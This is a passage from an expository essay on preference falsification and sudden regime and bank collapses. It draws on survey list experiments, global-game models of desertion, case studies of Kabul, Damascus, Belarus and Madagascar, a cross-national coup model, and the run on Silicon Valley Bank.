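The largest gaps come from China, where researchers ran online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020. Asked directly, about 94 percent supported Xi Jinping, but the list experiments gave an estimate of 65 to 70 percent. Between 85 and 89 percent said directly that China's system of government is best, compared with just over 50 percent in the list experiments. Most people said they wouldn't protest, and only 8 percent of those gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40 percent of respondents indicated that fear would keep them from protesting. The researchers thought true support might be even lower, because people worried about online surveillance might not trust a list either.

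Other list experiments in China have found much smaller gaps, and one found none. The setting may matter, since interviewers have seen respondents count the items on their fingers in person, which reveals their answer. The online surveys avoided that problem, but undercounting like that seen in Russia could have enlarged their gaps. Undercounting could hardly explain the answers about fear, because it makes a view look rarer, and this one appeared about five times as common under the list method.

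Hidden views can also mislead a government about why people support it. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) examines whether China's expansion of pensions and health insurance won people's trust. In a 2014 survey that asked directly, people who benefited more from welfare reported more trust in county officials. In a 2015 survey that used a list experiment, the relationship disappeared or even reversed. The surveys sampled different people, so some of the change may have other causes. Even so, officials who relied on the first survey might wrongly believe that welfare had won them loyalty.

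Counting the people who refuse to answer is not a good way to measure hidden preferences. Li and colleagues found that in earlier studies, richer, better educated and urban Chinese were less likely to refuse a sensitive question but more likely to give a false answer. A refusal may also only mean that the person didn't understand the question. *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* argues that as honesty becomes more dangerous, people move towards the answer the government wants rather than saying "don't know" more often.

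### When people misjudge one another

People can also say what they think when asked and still be badly wrong about what everyone else thinks. Psychologists use the term *pluralistic ignorance* for cases where most people hold a view but act against it because they believe most others don't share it.

In Saudi Arabia, fewer than 15 percent of women had jobs in 2017, and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from neighbourhoods in Riyadh, in sessions of 30. The men in a session typically knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in his session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy. About three-quarters guessed too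 low.

The researchers told half the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The service was chosen by 23 percent of the men who had not heard the number and 32 percent of those who had. Nearly all of this increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other men's wives, and 6 percent had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent. More of the informed men's wives also seemed to have found work, but the study was too small to be sure. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between conducting interviews from home and a better-paid version of the job in shopping malls. The company first told some of the women how many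 young married men supported women's work. Of those women, 33 percent chose the malls, compared with 18 percent of the rest.

The men might have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues included a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. It put support at 80 percent, against 82 percent when they asked directly, so the men weren't hiding their views from the researchers. But the men rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who discussed it least misjudged other men's views most. A survey from 2010–11 had found similar support, so the misjudgement may have lasted for years.

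The Saudi experiments show that correcting people's beliefs about one another can change what they do, as Kuran's model implies, though the risks were gossip and embarrassment rather than prison. They also show that a government or researcher can sometimes measure hidden preferences just by asking people what they think, asking what they think others think, and comparing the answers.

### Do people have a settled view to hide?

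All these methods assume that each person has one true private view, which may or may not match what they tell the interviewer. Blair and colleagues state this assumption openly. Some critics of cascade theory think that views and courage form during an upheaval. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argued that many Iranians did not know beforehand whether they would protest, and decided as they watched what others were doing. If he is right, even a perfect survey in 1977 could not have recorded these Iranians' willingness to march, because they didn't have it yet.

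Slee argues in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that preference falsification can be diagnosed only after an uprising. Until then, a nation of secret opponents looks exactly like a nation of contented citizens. He quotes the political theorist Xavier Marquez on Libya, where everyone in Tripoli seemed to support Muammar Gaddafi until he fell, and then everyone seemed to oppose him. Marquez thought it slightly absurd to ask how much of the earlier support was genuine. In his view, people had obeyed because of threats, rewards, habits, convictions and half-formed ideas about the future, and one can't expect to find their real opinion by taking away the threats.

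Slee also questions the assumption that protest becomes safer as crowds grow, which was not true at Tiananmen Square. People may join a large protest because it matters more, or because the country has divided and they have to choose a side. If so, their thresholds during a crisis may be very different from what they were a year earlier.

An experiment in Russia gives the critics some support. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) varied what people in four surveys read about Putin's popularity, and this changed how many approved of him. A list experiment suggested that people had changed their minds, and not just their answers. Private approval of Putin seems to depend partly on what people think others believe, and could fall quickly if they came to think others had turned against him.

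Cascade theory can accommodate much of this. Private preferences can change in both Kuran's model and Lohmann's, and at any moment some people will still be closer to acting than others. Slee also goes too far in saying that nobody can detect hidden views in advance. The Kenyan list experiment found something people would not admit, and the comparison with Castro could have shown that Russians were lying, but mostly didn't. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) uses respondents' patterns of answers across many questions to sort them into true supporters, open non-supporters and people who are probably pretending. This can provide evidence that some people are pretending, but it can't confirm that any particular person is.

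The critics' case is much stronger against forecasting. A list experiment measures whether people like a ruler, not their threshold, which is how many others would have to protest before they joined in. Two people who dislike the ruler equally may have thresholds of ten and ten million. As in Granovetter's crowds, the outcome can depend on tiny differences in thresholds, and a method that can be off by eight points in either direction could not detect them, even if it asked about thresholds. If thresholds change during the upheaval, the measurements would also soon be out of date.

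### What surveys can warn of

Surveys are better at showing changes in support than its true level. If people undercount by about the same amount each time, the error cancels out when researchers compare years. Putin's support rose by 15 points between June 2021 and June 2022 when people answered directly, and by about as much in the list experiments, so Frye and colleagues think it really rose after the invasion of Ukraine. If both measures fell for several years, that would be good evidence that a government's fundamentals were weakening, though it wouldn't show when the government might fall.

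A wide gap between what people think and what they believe others think is another warning sign, because an announcement, an election or a large march could close it quickly. Bursztyn and colleagues found such a gap by asking ordinary questions. But where honesty is dangerous, people may lie about their own views and about what they believe their neighbours think.

Visible repression is a poor guide to hidden opposition. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) compares the share of submitted books that Brazil's military government censored each year from 1964 to 1979 with the political killings it kept secret, which a truth commission documented decades later. Years with less censorship tended to have more killings, so someone watching only the censorship might have thought the government was becoming more tolerant. The pattern is uncertain because it covers so few years, but the reasoning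 applies elsewhere, since a government that can hide its violence has less need to repress people openly. Fear also keeps people from organising at all, which leaves no acts of opposition or repression to count.

Governments can commission their own surveys. In 1987 Zhao Ziyang, then prime minister of China, was worried about instability during the country's economic reforms and ordered twice-yearly surveys of city dwellers, according to American Affairs. Two years later, protesters filled Tiananmen Square. Zhao opposed using force against them and lost his position, and the army cleared the streets. A survey of the public mood would have been little help in predicting whether the soldiers would obey.

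## Why soldiers and officials abandon a regime all at once

Romania's soldiers obeyed Nicolae Ceaușescu for several days in December 1989 and fired on protesters, but on the morning of 22 December the army joined the protesters in the capital. Ivanes, in *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, judges that the soldiers had been reluctant from the start and carried on only until they realised that the regime could not be saved.

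A soldier who fights for a government that falls may face a firing squad, and so may one who deserts a government that survives. Whether the government survives depends largely on its soldiers, so each of them has to guess what the others will do. A soldier ordered to shoot has to pick a side that day, while a civilian who dislikes the government can stay indoors until the outcome is clear. The recruits of the Petrograd garrison faced this choice in 1917.

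### A soldier's bet

Suppose every soldier must decide tonight whether to desert, without knowing what the others will do. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of soldiers who must desert to bring it down, so a regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if at least 30 percent desert. A soldier who deserts gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives, where c is between 0 and 1. A soldier who stays gets nothing. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, use these rules to describe revolutions, currency attacks and bank runs.

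A soldier who deserts gains 1 − c if the regime falls and loses c if it survives. If p is the chance that it falls, deserting is the better choice on average when p × (1 − c) is larger than (1 − p) × c, which simplifies to p > c. With c at 0.4, a soldier deserts if he thinks the regime is more than 40 percent likely to fall.

Even when the regime's strength is common knowledge, the regime can either survive or fall if that strength is between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.5, for example, everyone stays if they expect the others to stay, and everyone leaves if they expect the others to leave. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in the first bank run example. A regime with a strength below 0 falls even if nobody deserts, and one with a strength above 1, perhaps because a foreign army protects it, survives even if everybody deserts.

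Morris and Shin (2000) showed in *Global Games* that uncertainty about which equilibrium will occur can disappear if each person observes the regime's strength, θ, with a small private error. A *global game* is a model in which people must guess what others will do from slightly different private information. In equilibrium, soldiers desert if their own estimate of θ falls below a cut-off.

Consider the soldier whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. He doesn't know the size of his own error, so he can't tell whether he is the gloomiest man in the army or the most cheerful. Morris and Shin prove that he should treat every possible share of comrades with lower estimates as equally likely. Those comrades are the ones who will desert. If the regime's strength is 0.7, he therefore puts the chance that at least 70 percent will desert at 30 percent. In general, he puts the chance that the regime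 will fall at 1 − θ. Since he is exactly undecided, that chance must equal c, so the critical strength, θ*, is given by

1 − θ* = c, or θ* = 1 − c.

A regime weaker than this falls, and a stronger one survives. If c is 0.4, the critical strength is 0.6.

A numerical example shows how sharp the break is. Suppose each soldier's estimate is wrong by at most half a percentage point, with all errors in that range equally likely. The cut-off for the estimates is then 0.601. A soldier with that estimate knows that the true strength is between 0.596 and 0.606. The regime falls if its strength is 0.6 or lower, so he sees a 40% chance that it falls, which leaves him exactly undecided. If the true strength is 0.59, all the estimates are between 0.585 and 0.595, and the whole army deserts. If it is 0.61, they are all between 0.605 and 0.615, and nobody deserts.

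The day before, both armies were in their barracks with no deserters. Even a foreign intelligence service that could measure a regime's strength to within five points, which would be remarkably accurate, could not tell them apart. In Granovetter's crowd, a small change in the mix of people changed the outcome, but here the army switches from one extreme to the other even though every soldier has the same hopes and fears.

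The small errors matter because they start a chain of reasoning. A soldier who thinks the regime's strength is below 0 deserts whatever the others do. One whose estimate is just above 0 expects about half the army to have lower estimates than his, and a regime that weak can't survive many departures, so he deserts too. That makes deserting safer for soldiers with slightly higher estimates, and so on up. A similar chain runs down from soldiers who think the regime is invulnerable, and the two meet at the cut-off. The reasoning holds even if there are no soldiers at either extreme, as long as nobody can rule them out.

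### What moves the cut-off

Attackers and rulers can both change c. If a deserter loses L when the regime survives and gains G when it falls, then c = L ÷ (L + G). With L at 2 and G at 3, c is 0.4. If the attackers promise to spare anyone who leaves in time and kill anyone who fights on, G rises to, say, 6, so c falls to 0.25 and the critical strength rises to 0.75. A regime with a strength of 0.7 was safe before the promise and now collapses, without first losing any soldiers or guns.

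Morris and Shin point out that people who hear a public announcement also learn what others have heard, so they may reasonably react to it more strongly than its content seems to justify. If public information is precise enough compared with what people know privately, the model can again have more than one equilibrium, and a broadcast could move an army from one to another.

Unlike the soldiers in the model, real soldiers don't all decide on one night, and those who wait can see who has already gone. Laboratory tests have found only limited support for the model's predictions, and theories in which people think just a few steps ahead often fit the results better. The formula is most useful for showing how a small difference in strength could produce a large difference in outcome, but it would be rash to use it to calculate when a particular army will break.

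### Kabul, August 2021

On 1 August 2021 Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani, announced a plan to turn the war against the Taliban around within six months. He fled the country two weeks later. The fullest official account is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by SIGAR, the American inspector general who oversaw spending on Afghan reconstruction. It relies heavily on interviews with former officials, who had reasons to blame one another, and the US defence and state departments mostly declined to help. A bipartisan commission is still working on a broader inquiry, and Congress has given it another year to finish (Rahmati 2026, *US Congress Extends Afghanistan War Commission's Mandate by One Year*).

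The government had depended on American aircraft, which carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019. In February 2020, in talks that excluded the Afghan government, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. It then cut back the strikes. Between April and June 2021, Afghanistan's own air force lost three-quarters of the American-contracted mechanics who kept it flying. Sami Sadat, the general who commanded the army in Helmand province, told SIGAR that after the agreement the average soldier switched to "survival mode" and became open to offers.

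The Taliban surrounded many isolated outposts, then telephoned the commanders or sent village elders to negotiate their surrender. One district police chief in Wardak province received more than ten calls before he gave up his command centre on 11 May. In Laghman province, elders negotiated for ten days over seven outposts, and at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons in return for safe passage. The elders told them, usually correctly, that no reinforcements were coming.

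The Taliban also lied about what others had agreed to. According to a former senior official, they told police that the Americans had secretly promised the Taliban the district, and offered 5,000 afghanis for the journey home. The police, many of whom had not been paid for months, left. Soldiers nearby assumed the police had made a deal and expected to be slaughtered, so they ran as well. At Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, some policemen were still fighting when the Taliban shouted through loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered. Each surrender made the next offer more believable, which SIGAR calls a snowball effect.

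The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and within ten days the Taliban held 33 of the 34 provinces. By the time President Ghani left on 15 August, six of the army's seven regional corps had surrendered or dissolved. A helicopter commander had reached Kabul the day before with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. He said that once Ghani had gone, anyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. The corps in Helmand fought two more days, until it received orders to stop.

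Some of this was military defeat. Soldiers in one besieged district were drinking rainwater, and others ran out of ammunition. Many men on the payroll did not exist. Shortly before the collapse, an official who had believed 14,000 police were defending Kandahar City learned that there were 700. A force in that condition might have lost without any cascade. But shortages and missing policemen don't explain why the pilots in Kabul left with working helicopters. Nor do they fully explain why the north, which had resisted the Taliban most fiercely in the 1990s, fell so early. The government had expected Helmand, in the south, to fall first and had sent its reinforcements there.

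Ghani had weakened the north by pushing aside its regional strongmen, whom he saw as corrupt rivals. Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, simulated a state in which factions repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or rebel. In the simulation, each departure leaves the remaining factions worse off, and the state is least stable when its leader has gathered the most power. They did not fit the simulation to data, so it offers only a possible explanation. The northern strongmen had also exaggerated their own following, and when they surrendered or fled, their militias quickly broke up.

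Fear of a cascade may even have helped cause it. For years American officers urged the government to abandon thousands of small checkpoints and concentrate its troops. Afghan leaders refused, partly because they thought a visible retreat would make them look weak and cause other areas to fall. So the troops stayed scattered in places that nobody could resupply, where the Taliban could approach them one group at a time.

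### The shrinking estimates

In April 2021, American intelligence warned that the Afghan government would "struggle to hold the Taliban at bay" if foreign forces withdrew their support. Until July, it assessed that the government could fall in as little as six months, according to Daily Sabah's *Taliban may close circle on Kabul in 30 days, capture in 90*. On 11 August, after the Taliban had taken nine provincial capitals in six days, a US defence official gave reporters a revised estimate that they could isolate Kabul in 30 days and capture it in 90. Martinez (2021), in *Kabul could soon fall to Taliban*, reported a slightly wider range of 30 to 60 days before the city was cut off. Kabul fell on 15 August, four days after the 90-day estimate.

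Others were further off. German intelligence thought the capital was unlikely to fall, according to the title of DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'*. Ghani flew to the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif to rally his forces, according to DW's *US warns Kabul could fall 'within 90 days'* (2021). Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 14 August.

The 90-day estimate would have been reasonable if the Taliban had needed to surround a city of several million people and fight their way in, but it gave too little weight to the possibility that nobody would defend the city. By mid-August every soldier in Kabul knew what had happened in the provinces and knew that his comrades knew it too, so Kabul, the last and largest city, took the least time to fall. Some Afghan and American officials believe that it would not have fallen that day if Ghani had stayed. If they are right, his departure triggered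 the fall, but it probably changed the date more than the outcome.

### Damascus, December 2024

Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had survived thirteen years of civil war when his regime collapsed in twelve days. The front lines had barely moved since 2020, and other governments were starting to treat him as the winner. The Arab League readmitted Syria in 2023, and Turkey's president offered in 2024 to meet him.

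On 27 November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ran much of Idlib province in the north-west, attacked government positions near Aleppo. By 30 November they held most of the city, which Assad's forces had fully retaken in 2016 after about four years of fighting. The rebels took Hama on 5 December and reached Homs two days later, while other groups rose in the south. Early on 8 December they entered Damascus, and Assad fled to Russia.

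The attackers do not seem to have expected the regime to collapse when they began. Turkish officials in close contact with the rebels said in the first days that the operation was meant to be limited and had grown because government troops were retreating. The rebels' military commander said after the victory that they had been planning for a year. Both accounts can be true, since a force can plan carefully to take a city and then find the road to the capital open.

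Assad's allies were surprised too. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that he had not expected the Syrian army to be so incapable or events to move so fast, and the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia was as surprised as the rest of the world. Israeli officials told reporters that the army's lines were giving way faster than they had expected. On 7 December, American officials were saying that Assad might lose power within days, perhaps by the following weekend, but he was gone by the next morning.

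Assad's regime had weakened but looked as strong as before. Russia was busy in Ukraine. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad, had been badly damaged by its war with Israel, and a ceasefire in that war took effect on the day the offensive began. Syrian conscripts earned the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month. Soldiers could not know how much help would come until they needed it. When little came to Aleppo, soldiers everywhere learned at the same time that they could expect little too.

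On 4 December Assad ordered a 50 percent pay rise for career soldiers. In the model, a raise should help a regime because deserters lose more if it survives. If L rises from 2 to 3 in the earlier example, c rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the critical strength drops from 0.6 to 0.5. But soldiers would benefit from the raise only if the government survived until payday, and Hama fell the next day. The rebels were also promising safety to soldiers who laid down their arms. Many soldiers changed into civilian clothes and walked home, and about 2,000 crossed into Iraq.

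Assad's long survival had misled people. Angeletos and colleagues extend their model over many periods and find that when a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not very weak, which discourages new attacks. That conclusion can become wrong if the regime's strength changes without people noticing. Outsiders were still judging the Syrian regime by what they had learned from the war up to 2020.

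### Belarus, where the security forces held

Soldiers and police do not always share the public's hostility to a ruler. In August 2020, official election results in Belarus gave 80 percent of the vote to Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, but few people believed them. Police detained nearly 7,000 people within days, and many came out of custody with injuries from beatings. On 16 August, well over 100,000 people filled the centre of Minsk, in a country of about nine million, and the next day workers at a state factory heckled Lukashenko. Weekly marches continued for months.

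Some police officers resigned, and a few filmed themselves throwing their uniforms into bins. Opposition supporters raised money for officers who quit. But no unit changed sides, and Lukashenko is still in power.

Officers could see from the marches that much of the public was against Lukashenko, but most of them probably knew that already. They learned much less about what other officers would do. They could infer little from an individual resignation, because one man leaving did not stop the riot police from turning up the next morning. Nine days after the vote, Lukashenko gave medals to about 300 members of the security forces, which showed everyone that the force was intact and that he would reward it.

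Russia also backed the regime. On 27 August Vladimir Putin said he had set up a reserve of Russian police to go to Belarus if the situation got out of control, and in September he promised a $1.5 billion loan. An officer could now expect the regime to survive even if many of his colleagues left, which in the model means a strength near or above 1. Afghan soldiers, by contrast, had heard their foreign protector announce a date for leaving.

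The protesters were peaceful, which probably also affected the officers' choice. The opposition had no territory where a defector would be safe. In September activists published the names of more than a thousand officers. This threat could push others to leave before they were named, but an officer already on the list might have concluded that only Lukashenko could protect him.

Saying that Lukashenko survived because his regime was strong is circular if its survival is the only evidence of its strength. Putin's promise of support is better evidence because he made it publicly while the outcome was still uncertain. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of foreign support from the other differences between Minsk, Kabul and Damascus.

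### Madagascar, where one unit was enough

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar on 25 September 2025. The security forces suppressed them for two weeks, and the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths in the first days. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protests continued. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit based near the capital, urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot and escorted the crowd into the city's main square. The next day the unit installed its own choice as head of the army, and the armed forces minister accepted him. Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October a CAPSAT colonel took power.

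CAPSAT had also mutinied in 2009, when its support helped bring Rajoelina to office. Soldiers who saw it change sides again had a precedent for what would follow, and the ceremony for the new army chief showed all of them at once that the others had accepted the change. An officer in Minsk wondering whether to resign had no such signal.

### Seven decades of coups

A writer can easily make a model fit a single case after the fact. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) instead fits a global game to coup attempts in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. At least one attempt occurred in 839 country-years, about 8 percent of the total, and the plotters succeeded in 376 of them. A coup involves far fewer people than a revolution, but each officer still wants to know whether the others will join.

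In the first stage of their model, an attempt happens if the expected gain from overthrowing the government, b, is positive. In the second, the participants decide whether to join. When their information is nearly perfect, the attempt succeeds if the regime's strength is at or below b ÷ (1 + b). This is the same cut-off as before, since b is the gain from joining a successful coup divided by the loss from joining a failed one, or (1 − c) ÷ c.

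Separating the two stages helps distinguish conditions that make coups more tempting from those that make them easier. Higher incomes, faster growth and more democratic institutions went with fewer attempts. In a simulation, raising every country's democracy score by one standard deviation would have prevented about 7 percent of coups. This figure is meant as an illustration, because democracy may also affect growth and other factors that the simulation holds fixed.

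The results on turnout look striking:

| Strength of the attempt | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Strong | 11 | 71 |

However, nobody measured how many people took part. Baker and colleagues treated an attempt as weak if the database labels it a conspiracy and as strong if it labels it popular. The database probably labels a plot a conspiracy if the authorities uncover it before it starts, and such plots would almost always fail. A successful coup may also attract a crowd, or be remembered as having had one, and so be labeled popular. The table is consistent with turnout deciding whether an attempt succeeds, but it would probably look much the same if attempts were labeled according to how they ended.

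Rulers' measures to prevent coups were associated with weaker regimes. In the simulation, increasing these measures by one standard deviation produced about 15 percent more successful coups. The researchers suspect that frightened rulers adopt such measures because they are already in danger. Ghani may be an example. A historian of Afghanistan told SIGAR that Ghani removed capable generals because he feared a coup, which left weaker commanders to face the Taliban.

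In most versions of the model that include country characteristics, a typical participant's error about the regime's strength is about 1.75 times as large as the normal variation in strength. This rough figure depends on where the researchers draw the line between weak and strong attempts. If it is even approximately right, people who risk their lives in a coup know little more about their chances than an outsider with good statistics. A sudden jump from no deserters to a whole army deserting requires small errors, and two-thirds of the attempts fall in the middle row of the table, where turnout was moderate and the attempt was about as likely to succeed as to fail.

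## Why depositors run on a bank, and whether bank failures can be predicted

A soldier who deserts a government that survives may be killed, but a depositor who withdraws from a bank that survives loses only a little interest and perhaps the manager's goodwill. Suppose a small company values that loss at 1 and would lose 19 by leaving its money in a bank that failed. By the rule for the soldier's bet, it should withdraw if it thinks the chance of failure is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5 percent. This means it can sensibly join a run even if it thinks the bank is 90 percent likely to survive.

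Runs can therefore start on much weaker evidence than mutinies. They are also easier to study, because American banks have reported their accounts since the 1860s and thousands of them have failed, while no government publishes how many of its soldiers would desert.

### Why a healthy bank can fail

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of a bank run in 1983, and a Federal Reserve journal reprinted it as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (2000). *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains the model with an example small enough to check by hand.

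A hundred people each have $1 to invest. Each dollar invested pays $2 after two years, but only the original $1 if the investment is sold after one year. Twenty-five of the hundred will need their money after one year, perhaps because they fall ill. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and nobody can check whether a person who asks for money early needs it.

People who invest on their own get $1 if they are unlucky and $2 if they are not. A bank can take everyone's dollar, make the same investments, and promise $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year or about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two. The average payment falls from $1.75 to $1.68, but cautious people will accept that to get more if they are unlucky. Diamond measures satisfaction as 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount received. By that measure, investing alone is worth 0.375 on average and the bank's offer is worth 0.391.

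The bank can keep its promise if only the 25 people who need money withdraw it. They take 25 × $1.28 = $32, so the bank sells $32 of its investments and keeps $68. A year later the $68 has become $136, which gives the other 75 people about $1.81 each.

The trouble is that the other 75 can also withdraw early. Let f be the share of depositors who withdraw after one year. Then

payment to each person who waits = 2 × (1 − 1.28f) ÷ (1 − f).

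| People who withdraw after one year | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

Someone who doesn't need the money compares the figure in the right-hand column with the $1.28 available today. Waiting is better if 50 people are going to withdraw, but withdrawing is better if 57 are. The tipping point is 56.25 percent of depositors. Everyone has to choose at the same moment, so each person's choice depends on how many withdrawals they expect.

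If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, the 75 depositors who can wait do so, and there are 25 withdrawals. If everyone expects 100, those 75 also withdraw because they would get nothing by waiting. Both outcomes are equilibria. In a run, the bank sells all its investments for $100, pays 78 people in full and has 16 cents left for the next in line. Depositors receive $100 in total, instead of the $168 they would have received if only 25 had withdrawn. The bank made no bad loans and told no lies, and its investments would have doubled in value if it had held them.

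Small doubts don't move depositors from one equilibrium to the other. If people expect 27 withdrawals instead of 25, those who can wait still do. For a run to start, expected withdrawals have to jump past 56, and Diamond argues that this takes an event that nearly everyone sees and believes the others have seen too. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could be enough even if many readers know it is wrong, because they may still expect other readers to believe it. He adds that banks once had good reason to build large lobbies and hire fast tellers, because passers-by who saw a queue on the pavement would conclude that a run had begun.

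The model shows that a run is possible but gives no probability for it. If runs worked this way, they would hit sound banks about as often as weak ones, and banks' financial statements would not help predict them.

### Two ways to stop a run

A bank could announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who come. At least $68 would then stay invested whatever anyone did, so those who waited could count on $1.81 and nobody would have a reason to run. The bank would never have to turn anyone away. But this works only if exactly 25 people need money. When the number varies, the bank may turn away a twenty-sixth person who is also ill.

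Deposit insurance avoids that problem. The government promises to pay depositors in full if the bank can't, and people believe it because a government can raise taxes. As long as they believe it, they don't run, and the promise costs little. Diamond warns that insurance can also create bad incentives if regulators are careless, since insured customers have no reason to care what their bank does with the money.

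Deposit insurance in the United States normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. This fully protects nearly every family, but not a company that keeps a payroll above that limit in the bank.

### How a bank's health affects the danger

Most runs follow bad news about a bank or the economy, which suggests that a bank's health matters more than Diamond and Dybvig's model implies. Diamond's formula shows one reason. If the bank still promises $1.28 after one year but its investments pay $1.60 after two years instead of $2, the tipping point drops from 56 to 42 percent of depositors. At $1.50 it is 34 percent. Below about $1.41, people who wait get less than $1.28 even if only the 25 percent of depositors who need money withdraw, so everybody should run.

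The economists Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner built a full theory on this idea in 2005. They assumed that each depositor sees the bank's condition with a small private error, as the soldiers did in the global game of desertion, and this again leaves a single cut-off. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, describe what the theory implies for banks of different strength:

- **A very weak bank** is insolvent, meaning that its assets cannot cover its debts. Depositors withdraw whatever they expect others to do.
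- **A moderately weak bank**, just below the cut-off, could have paid everyone if they had stayed calm. They run because each expects the others to run.
- **A bank above the cut-off** has no run.

In this theory, a run is still partly a panic, because it destroys some banks that could have survived. But runs no longer happen at random, so someone who knew each bank's condition and the cut-off could list the banks that would fail.

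The theories therefore make different predictions about the banks that failed. If Diamond and Dybvig's model describes most failures, the failed banks should have looked much like the ones that survived. If Goldstein and Pauzner's does, they should have been weak but often still solvent. In an older and simpler view, banks fail because they have lost their money, and a run only reveals the loss. If that is right, most failed banks should have been insolvent before the run.

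### Silicon Valley Bank before the run

Silicon Valley Bank, in Santa Clara, California, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its customers included nearly half of American venture-backed technology and life-science companies. *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, describes how the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when investors put large sums into start-ups and the start-ups deposited the money there.

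The bank put much of this money into long-term, government-backed bonds that paid low fixed interest. When interest rates rose sharply in 2022, newer bonds paid more, and the market value of the old ones fell. Accounting rules let the bank keep most of them on its books at roughly the price it had paid, because it planned to hold them until they matured. If it sold some of those, it would generally have to show the rest at market value too. At the end of 2021, the market value of these bonds was about $1.3 billion below their book value. A year later the gap was $15.2 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank's equity, which absorbs losses before depositors do, was $15.5 billion.

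Whether the bank was already insolvent depends on how one values those bonds. They would have paid back in full at maturity, but the bank could hold them that long only if its customers kept their deposits there, and start-ups were withdrawing cash to pay their bills because new investment had dried up. In Goldstein and Pauzner's terms, the bank was near the line between one that could survive if everyone stayed calm and one that would fail even then.

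About 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at similar large banks. Diamond's example roughly shows why this matters. If 41 of the hundred depositors are uninsured and all of them run, a quarter of the 59 insured depositors also withdraw because they need their money anyway. That makes about 56 withdrawals, just short of the tipping point. If 94 are uninsured and all of them run, the total is about 95.

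Much of this was public. The bank had disclosed the losses on its bonds, and the Financial Times wrote about them on 22 February 2023. Traders had been increasing their bets against the bank's shares since April 2022. Yet on 1 March, 12 of the stock analysts who followed the bank recommended buying its shares, 11 holding them, and one selling them. The rating agency Moody's had not changed the bank's rating since 2007.

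### Three days in March

On Wednesday 8 March 2023 the bank announced that, to strengthen its finances, it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. On the same day Silvergate, a smaller bank with many cryptocurrency customers, announced that it was closing.

On Thursday 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. That averages $29 million a minute over 24 hours.

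That evening and into Friday morning, the bank told its supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion in further withdrawals during the day. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that was about 85 percent of its deposits. The bank had nowhere near enough cash, or assets to borrow against, to cover the withdrawals. California's banking regulator closed it on the morning of Friday 10 March.

The Federal Reserve's (2023) review gives few exact times because, as its preface explains, it covers events only up to 8 March, but the order of events is clear enough. Silicon Valley Bank survived a year of growing losses, then failed within two days of announcing a plan to repair them. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called this ironic. Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank* quotes his view that the overdue steps to strengthen the bank had "sparked" the run.

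Diamond's point about shared news helps explain why. A careful reader of the accounts could have known about the losses months earlier, but could not have known how many others had read them. Wednesday's announcement reached every customer and investor at once, and each knew that the others had seen it. It also revealed that the bank needed money it had not yet found. People who spoke to the inspector general's team said the bank should have announced completed steps rather than intentions. Its managers had assumed that loyalty would keep customers from leaving.

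The customers were also less independent of one another because many start-ups shared investors. An investor who told thirty companies to move their money could move thirty deposits with one email. A bank with the same total deposits spread among thousands of unconnected families would have had to lose many more customers before it reached a tipping point.

### What the investors were doing

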